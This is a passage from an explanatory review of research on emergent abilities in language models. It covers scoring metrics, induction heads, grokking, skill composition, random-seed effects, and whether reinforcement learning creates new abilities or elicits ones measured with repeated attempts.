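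Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below the 2.2 threshold. This supports the claim that an ability can be absent until loss falls to a certain level, even under a continuous metric, but it gives little support to the claim that abilities arrive all at once. The threshold is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues warn against comparing it with other models' losses.

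The MMLU threshold may partly reflect the test's multiple-choice format. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested Chinchilla models on six MMLU topics. The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance only when researchers scored it on the text of the correct answer rather than its letter (A, B, C or D). It seems the model could identify some correct answers but couldn't match them to their letters, and a continuous score based on the letter's probability would miss that too. The format probably doesn't fully explain the threshold, though, because in Du and colleagues' experiments, performance on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

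Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, raise a related objection. Developers increasingly use knowledge of the benchmark tasks when they choose training data. The test questions stay out of the training data, so this isn't cheating, but it prepares some models for a type of test much better than others. When the researchers adjusted for this, emergent behaviour largely vanished, including in cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. If the researchers are right, some thresholds that remain under a continuous metric reflect how familiar a model is with the type of test.

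Averages can also mislead by hiding changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance at first fell on hard questions and rose on easy ones, so the average hardly moved. Performance on both improved only as models grew further.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed two sets of public benchmark results, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size, although several used harsh metrics. This fits poorly with both the view that abilities jump with scale and the view that harsh metrics create the jumps, but averaging may explain it. If models from different developers cross a threshold at different sizes, the average over thousands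 of them will be smooth even if every family has a jump.

The evidence now suggests that some jumps disappear when performance is measured differently, but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reaches this conclusion because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and inside networks during training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs that differed only in their random starting values could split into successes and failures even when performance was measured by loss.

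### When only a complete answer counts

Another reply is that the mathematics is right but doesn't matter. Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the person asking. If people need exact answers, a jump in how often the model gives them is a real change in what it is good for.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak develops this argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If individual jumps vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle 2% of the time. The rate is 16%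 at an average of 95 centimetres, 50% at a metre and 98% at 110 centimetres. A coach who measured the height of the jumps would see steady improvement, but each jump still either clears the hurdle or doesn't.

Barak thinks many real tasks are like this, especially those that need reasoning, because a model has to get a series of steps right and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. If so, the all-or-nothing score reflects the task itself, and Schaeffer and colleagues' own formula gives a reason to take jumps seriously. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about once in 170 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about nine times in ten.

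This is especially true in mathematics and code. A proof with one false step is invalid, and Lean will reject it no matter how good the other steps are. A program with one misplaced bracket may not run at all. Both would score well on token edit distance. Those scores may be useful to someone studying how a network learns, but they don't give a mathematician a valid proof of the theorem.

A mechanical checker can also make the chain more likely to succeed, because a system can discard an invalid step and try another, as Polu and Sutskever's prover did. Suppose each of 100 steps succeeds 95% of the time, and the model can retry a failed step once. If the attempts are independent, each step now succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.6% to 78%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the chain. Even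 so, a modest change in how a system uses a checker can look like a large jump in ability, even though the model is the same.

### Could anyone have named the threshold?

The paper supports the conclusion that a sharp curve on a benchmark is not enough to show a sharp change inside the model, because smooth improvement combined with a harsh scoring rule can produce the same curve. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, made a much broader claim in the subheading of its article about the work, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". A claim of sudden internal change needs other evidence. Zhao recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for something inside the network that changes before the visible jump.

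Predicting an ability is harder than explaining its curve afterwards. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, Li said, the abilities are still unpredictable. Wei makes the same complaint about replacing exact match with smoother metrics. The 2022 catalogue had already shown that loss on some tasks improved in small models while their accuracy stayed near chance, but this hadn't let anyone predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

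Under this formula, a small error in predicting token accuracy can become a large error in predicting exact match. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get 98% of tokens right on a 100-token answer, and it gets 99%. The forecaster would have predicted 13% exact match, but the actual rate would be 37%. The forecaster also needs to know how many steps the task has and how likely the model is to get each one right. Barak doubts that this is possible for many real tasks, since people often can't break a problem into simpler parts until they have solved it. If so, even a perfect forecast of a larger model's loss might not show which new tasks it could do.

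Schaeffer seems to have come to see prediction as a separate problem. After the 2023 paper, he and other colleagues wrote *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), about why specific abilities are still hard to predict when pretraining loss is not.

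## Why might a network learn an ability suddenly?

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics, so scoring can't be their only cause. Training changes each parameter only slightly at each step, which makes it puzzling that an ability should appear all at once. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but they don't all explain the same kind of jump. A single model can gain an ability within a short stretch of its training. In a series of fully trained models, the large ones can have an ability that the small ones lack, as in Wei and colleagues' graphs. A jump during training need not produce a jump across sizes, because every model in the series might gain the ability early in training, and then all the finished models would have it.

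### Induction heads

Most language models are *transformers*, networks whose layers contain *attention heads*. For each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from the tokens with high weights. These weights are called the head's *attention pattern*.

An *induction head* continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a story contains the name "Dursleys", split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and "Durs" has just appeared again. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it, so the first "leys" carries the mark "Durs". The induction head, in a later layer, gives a high weight to any token whose mark matches the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The rule works even on random sequences that never occurred in training.

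*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how much each model gained from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. This means the models went from giving the correct token at position 500 at most 1.16 times the probability they gave the correct one at position 50 to giving it about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was widespread enough to make a visible bump in the average loss, whereas the effect of learning a skill like arithmetic would be far too small to see.

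Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because the measure is a difference between two losses. The only threshold in scale was between one layer and two. Models with more than one layer jumped in about the same window of training and ended with about the same score, regardless of size. One-layer models never made the change, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

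Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could use the preceding token directly, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small trained models that had only attention layers, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared. For large models, they had only correlational evidence, some of it based on 15 snapshots of training. When those models improved, they may have been learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

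Toy models show the jump in more detail. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to pick the right label using examples in its context. It first learned to guess between the two labels in those examples, ignoring the three other possible labels. Then its loss dropped suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99% as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a toy network with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the induction head. Training those three alone gave very similar results. The jump is probably sudden because each part of the induction head is of little use without the others, so training has only a weak signal to follow until all of them have partly formed.

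### Delayed learning of modular addition

Another well-studied jump comes from clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97. It solved nearly all of its training problems within 1,000 steps. It solved almost none of the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. They called this delayed jump *grokking*.

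The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In a similar task of combining permutations, when the network trained on 25–30% of the problems, removing one percentage point of the problems raised the median learning time by 40–50%. At that rate, learning from 25% of the problems would take five to eight times as long as learning from 30%.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 addition problems modulo 113. Its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training problems. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle, where adding angles takes care of the wrap-around. For inputs a and b, it scored each possible answer c by adding up several waves of the form

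cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One wave with k = 1 would hardly separate the correct answer from its neighbours, since an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Added with equal weights, these waves give the correct answer a score of 5 and an answer off by one a score of about −2.

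Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They calculated the loss using only the five waves, and then the loss on the training problems with those waves removed. These measures showed three phases:

- **Passes 0 to 1,400.** The network memorised its training problems and made no use of the five waves.
- **Passes 1,400 to 9,400.** The loss from the waves alone began to fall, and the loss without them rose. The network was coming to rely on the algorithm even for problems it had memorised, but its loss on new problems stayed flat.
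- **Passes 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised answers faded and the loss on new problems suddenly dropped. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, a training rule that steadily shrinks parameters.

The jump in accuracy therefore came after about 8,000 passes of gradual change. This is good evidence that an ability can partly form before any test of the network's answers reveals it. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to define their measures, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

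The role of weight decay is less certain. Their networks showed the delayed jump only with weight decay or a similar constraint, but Power and colleagues saw it in a division experiment without weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in algorithmic tasks. So the delay depends on the training as well as the task.

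Grokking also differs from the jumps in pretraining. In grokking, a network that has already memorised its training examples later starts to succeed on new ones. When induction heads form during pretraining, the training loss drops.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how abilities could arrive suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. It proposes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called *quanta*, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the average loss.

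For a toy example, suppose that each token requires exactly one skill, and that the skill in place k on the list is needed for a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They add up to 1, and far down the list they fall roughly as 1/k². Let the loss on a token be 3 if the model lacks the skill and 1 if it has it. Once the model has learned the first n skills, a share 1/(n + 1) of tokens still require a missing one, so the average loss is

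L(n) = 1 + 2/(n + 1)

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that require skill 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.200 | 3 |
| 24 | 1.080 | 3 |
| 49 | 1.040 | 3 |
| 50 | 1.039 | 1 |
| 99 | 1.020 | 1 |
| 199 | 1.010 | 1 |

When the model learns skill 50, the probability it gives to the correct token rises from 5% to 37% wherever that skill is needed. But only one token in 2,550 needs it, so the average loss falls by less than 0.001.

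The same list of skills can produce jumps both across model sizes and during training. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large has room for twice as many skills, and each skill appears only above a certain model size. If a model instead needs 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it, skill 50 requires 2.55 million tokens and skill 100 requires 10.1 million, so the model learns one skill after another as training continues.

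Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Real text fits the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of different sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most tokens depend on many quanta, or that learning is gradual and there are no quanta. They acknowledge that the second explanation may be simpler. The sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

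*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the theory by mathematically deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks. However, it suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. The quantization model is therefore best understood as showing that sudden abilities are compatible with a smooth scaling law, so a smooth curve for average loss is not evidence against them.

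### Tasks that need several skills

A task that combines skills can stay out of reach until the last of them is good enough. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in small image generators. They trained a model on pictures showing four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and size, then asked it for one it had never seen, a small blue triangle. The model learned shape and size early but had trouble with the colour. A score that added its success on the three properties rose smoothly, but one that multiplied them stayed low until late in training, then rose suddenly when the model learned to change the colour.

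They also give a simple formula. If a model has probability p of learning each skill in any one step, never forgets it, and needs n independent skills, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05:

| Steps | Has one particular skill | Has all ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 64% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

This is the exact-match argument with skills in place of tokens. Composition can therefore explain why a model suddenly becomes useful for a task without any sudden change inside it. In the image experiment, however, the model also learned one of the component skills late.

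A model cannot learn every combination of skills separately, because there are too many. A thousand skills can form about 41 billion groups of four. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take scaling laws as given and argue mathematically that models become competent at combinations of skills at very similar scales to the basic skills themselves. If they are right, a model can quickly become able to do many tasks that combine skills in ways its training data never did.

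*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives a sharper threshold by treating skills as points that become linked at random. A model can do a task if a path connects all the skills it needs. In a large random network, a connected group containing a substantial share of the skills forms only once the average skill has more than one link. With 1.5 links per skill, the group contains about 58% of them, and with three links 94%. The chance that four particular skills all belong to it rises from almost nothing at one link to 12% at 1.5 and 78% at three. The suddenness here comes from the way the skills connect, though a test that mixes tasks with different thresholds would still show a smoother rise.

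### Learning where to attend

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, published in June 2026 by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, looks for the cause of such jumps in real language models. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the starting values, and copies of the model saved throughout each run.

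They gave the models four simple tasks:

- copying the end of a string that had appeared earlier
- completing a repeated word
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient

The main tests used a single prompt for each task. A model counted as having the ability if the correct token was its most likely next token at the end of training. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size.

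When a network learns an ability suddenly during training, the ability can also seem to appear suddenly with scale. The point at which a model learns it varies between runs, and larger models tend to reach that point sooner. When training stops at a fixed point, more of the large models have already learned the ability. The small models that haven't learned it appear to lack the ability, although some might have gained it with more training.

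The researchers also tracked a continuous metric, the probability that a model gave to the correct token. This probability stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training the copies were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the change could have been gradual within that interval. It was still quick compared with a full run of 143,000 steps.

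To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last copy without the ability with the first copy that had it. They ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded its attention patterns. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier copy, but *patched* one head by replacing its attention pattern with the later version. After testing every head separately, they patched up to 16 of the most helpful ones together. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could, although its parameters were unchanged. Patching more heads helped more, so no single head contained the ability.

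The researchers brought the ability out by intervening, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The result suggests that the earlier model already had most of the necessary machinery and mainly wasn't attending to the right places. But they selected the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement, which makes success more likely. In the largest models, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, though the overlap was far from complete. The ability also appeared at different times for different prompts, so an average over many prompts could look smoother than the result for any one of them.

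Artificial tasks help explain why the right attention pattern is hard to find. In one, a transformer read 16 bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each depending on three of the originals. There are 560 possible groups of three, and attending to only one or two of the right bits gives no clue to the answer. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped as the network learned one output after another. When Baherwani and colleagues directed its attention towards the correct bits, it learned almost immediately. In another task, the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps when the input was made longer, but directing its attention in the same way solved the problem.

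Networks with more attention heads learned faster in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads raise the chance that one finds it. This would explain why larger models learn sooner, although adding layers made the 16-bit task harder. A different architecture learned that task about ten times faster than a transformer.

### The same model with different random seeds

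If learning depends partly on luck, a single run at each size can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit addition. They trained 200 networks at each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could do the longer addition and one that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so it was not caused by scoring answers by exact match.

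In the smallest networks, no run succeeded. Successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers or, when the team varied width, two attention heads per layer. Beyond that point, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a larger size. A researcher with one run per size would probably see that jump.

Suppose the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Training one model at each size might give two failures followed by three successes, which looks like a threshold at the third size. But training ten models at the second size would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. That success would show that the second size is large enough, even though most models of that size fail.

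Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in larger models, which were impractical to train repeatedly from scratch. They took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero, because it hadn't learned the required answer format, and a group that scored at or above the level of guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly at or above the level of guessing, but so did all the smaller ones when the share of exam questions rose above 20%. Increasing that share therefore changed the odds in much the same way as adding parameters. The experiment mostly concerned recovering a test format, so it is weaker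 evidence about learning a new kind of reasoning.

Larger models aren't always more likely to learn an ability. In a task about forming English questions, networks with three layers applied the grammar inconsistently and scored around 70%. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. In a counting task, making networks wider lowered the share of successful runs over part of the range of widths, then raised it again.

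These results make it more plausible that GPT-3's jump in addition accuracy at 13 billion parameters was partly luck, but one run at each size is not enough to confirm it.

### From small models to frontier systems

The studies that repeated training many times used small models. The largest Pythia model in the sparse-attention study took about 7 × 10^20 operations to train, and the largest runs of 2025 took more than 100,000 times as many. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Okawa and colleagues compare their image generators to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists study, which are useful for forming hypotheses but don't establish how a human brain works.

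Induction heads give the best reason to expect some continuity, since the same change appeared across a wide range of model sizes. But they are a very simple mechanism, while writing a long proof may require thousands of separate skills. The theories disagree about how such an ability would develop. If each skill improves the result a little, many small jumps will add up to steady progress, but if the proof fails whenever one skill is missing, progress will stay hidden until the network learns the last one.

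A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, will almost certainly have learned to copy a string, whatever its seed. Luck would matter more for abilities that it can only just learn. If one frontier model lacks such an ability and the next has it, the difference could come from scale, chance or both.

The small-model studies also leave out much of what now separates one generation of models from the next, including large-scale reinforcement learning and long reasoning at inference. They still give good reason to believe that neural networks can gain abilities suddenly, even when the scoring does not exaggerate the change. To show that a particular ability in a frontier system arose this way, researchers would need copies of the system saved during training. Ideally, they would also identify an internal change that brings out the ability when transferred to an earlier copy.

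## Could smaller models already do it, but only rarely?

Most tests allow only one or a few attempts per question, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts usually gets the same score as one that never succeeds. The difference matters because making a thousand attempts often takes little computing.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model can give different answers to the same question because the software that runs it usually picks each token at random, following the model's probabilities. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

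pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.001:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The formula also shows that repeated failures don't rule out a small chance of success. If a model fails all k attempts, p could still be as high as about 3/k (with 95% confidence). That is 2.3% after 128 failures, 0.3% after 1,024 and 0.03% after 10,000.

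Researchers usually report the average of pass@k over all the problems in a test, also called *coverage*, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Coverage depends on how the successes are spread across problems. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest scores 10% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time also scores about 10% with one attempt, but nearly 100% with a hundred.

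### Why a checker matters

One correct answer among 999 wrong ones is useful only if someone can find it. Lean's checker finds it, so a system that combines the model with the checker solves the problem. Without a checker, the system has to choose some other way, such as taking the most common answer, and it will almost never choose one that came up once in a thousand attempts.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between producing a correct answer and being able to pick it out. (This Brown is not the first author of the GPT-3 paper.) They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when the system had to pick one answer without knowing the solution, its accuracy improved at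 most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Models may have as many rare successes outside formal domains, but they are much harder to use there.

Repeated attempts also give a checker more chances to make mistakes. If a set of tests wrongly accepts one bad program in a thousand, there is a 63% chance that it will accept at least one of a thousand bad programs. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that on 35 of 122 programming problems, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests.

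### Measuring very low success rates

The most direct way to measure a tiny success rate is to let the model keep trying until it succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. For each question, they generated answers until one or two were right, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is 1/K.

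One of their tasks was naming a film from a row of emoji, a well-known example of an emergent ability. The largest model succeeded only 0.26% of the time, which would usually look like zero on a short test. Across their main tasks, Hu and colleagues detected success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with size. They followed approximately

p = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. This is what one would expect if the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of N.

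On eight other tasks, the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. In three of them, the smallest one or two models never succeeded within the limit. In the other five, success rates rose smoothly but sped up relative to the formula. Hu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps can't explain this acceleration, because if each step follows the formula, the hardest step slows growth in the overall success rate. They suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for a task and that a better one takes over as models grow. This fits the curves, but they call their test of it superficial.

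So some abilities that seem to appear from nothing can already be measured in smaller models. The method can't show this for multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone succeeds about 25% of the time.

### How coverage grows

Brown and colleagues tried the same idea on more capable models and harder tasks:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
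| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | School mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

A weaker model with 250 attempts fixed more of the SWE-bench Lite bugs than the best system at the time, which fixed 43% with a single attempt. On 130 school-level formal proof problems written in Lean, Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts both passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, though the Lean results followed the fitted curve less closely than the others.

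The 57% for Pythia-160M may be inflated by lucky guesses, because the grader checked only the final answer and many answers in MATH are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 of a larger Llama model's worked solutions to easier problems and found over 90% of them sound, but that model has fifty times as many parameters as Pythia-160M. The results for code and Lean are stronger evidence, because a working program or a valid proof is very hard to guess.

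### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Much recent progress in mathematics and code has come from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This training might create new abilities, or it might be *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. To find out, researchers compare the trained model with the *base model* it started from. If training only makes rare successes common, the base model should match the trained model given enough attempts.

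*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained versions did better on a single attempt. In most of the tests, the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts.

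Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves 80 of them half the time and the other 20 never. Its single-attempt score rises from 10% to 40%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve all 100, and the trained model only 80. Training strengthens the approaches that already succeed most often, and it can suppress others that a few problems need. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and a checker help most on these rarely solved problems, so a model with a better single-attempt score can be worse for search.

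Guessing is a serious concern here too. One of the tests was AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random would have p = 0.001, and with 1,024 attempts per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution. The sample is small, but the results for code, where guessing is nearly impossible, followed the same pattern.

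They also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, as expected if training had only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but they checked this on just two problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised coverage well above the base model's at every number of attempts.

### Problems that the base model never solved

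Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with problems that a model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why for one widely used method. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

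If p = 0.001, the pass@k formula gives a 0.8% chance that a group of 8 attempts contains a success, and a 40% chance for a group of 512. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used larger groups to continue training a model from ProRL, an earlier project by the chip company NVIDIA that extended reinforcement learning to thousands of steps with 16 attempts per problem. The model had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps, but it started improving again when the team raised the number of attempts to 512. At least part of the apparent limit therefore came from the training recipe.

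ProRL is often cited as evidence that long training adds abilities, because its model improved on letter puzzles that the base model had done badly on. But the gain didn't carry over well to hard school mathematics. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected problems that open models had failed in 1,024 attempts. The ProRL model and others trained by reinforcement learning did poorly on them, even with 1,024 attempts.

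The clearest case of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of programming tasks called DELTA. In one family of tasks, the model has to write a program, in a language the researchers invented, for a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct programs, also failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model still solved under 1% of the problems. Then its success rate jumped, and it ended up solving nearly all of them.

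Even this doesn't prove that p was zero at the start. At the usual settings, 450 steps involve about 350,000 attempts, enough to find a success that occurs once in 100,000 tries. But the model went from failing 128 times in a row to almost never failing, which is a new ability in any practical sense. With the same recipe, the success rate on a harder family of factory puzzles stayed at zero despite the partial credit.

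Yue and colleagues tested models on school mathematics and ordinary code, which are common in pretraining data, while Sun and colleagues used an invented factory language that doesn't appear there. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether this difference explains the disagreement. They controlled everything a small model had seen, pretraining it on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, although it raised the single-attempt score. When they instead applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20. The model had only 100 million parameters, but the result reconciles the two sides well,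 because it suggests that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do when the training problems are slightly too hard for it.

### Newer tests of the question

Total coverage can hide new abilities if the model loses others at the same time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

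Such gains are hard to count. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of succeeding if researchers simply repeat the test. Some problems will therefore seem newly solvable even without training. Total coverage doesn't have this bias, and Chen and colleagues raised it on difficult tests by training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. A refined version of the method mainly prevented losses in coverage. At 256 attempts, it improved on the base model by 10 percentage points on AIME 2025, which is only 3 of the 30 problems, and by less than half a point on the three other tests.

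Cai and colleagues got larger gains by combining reinforcement learning with training on a stronger model's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model's solutions may have supplied the new ideas, though, so this doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

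*Select and Improve* (2026) similarly reports that what a model learns through reinforcement learning depends on its earlier training. A model already trained on examples of two linked problems learned to solve chains of three to five. A model that had the separate skills but hadn't been trained on linked examples didn't improve at all. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, so the need for linked examples may depend on the task.

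Adding an ability is also harder to distinguish from drawing one out when a problem has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can let a model solve problems that were previously out of reach just by making it more reliable at steps it already knows. On a problem with 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 98% raises the rate of complete solutions from about one in 70,000 attempts to about one in three. The model could already do each step before training, but a thousand attempts would almost certainly not have produced a complete solution.

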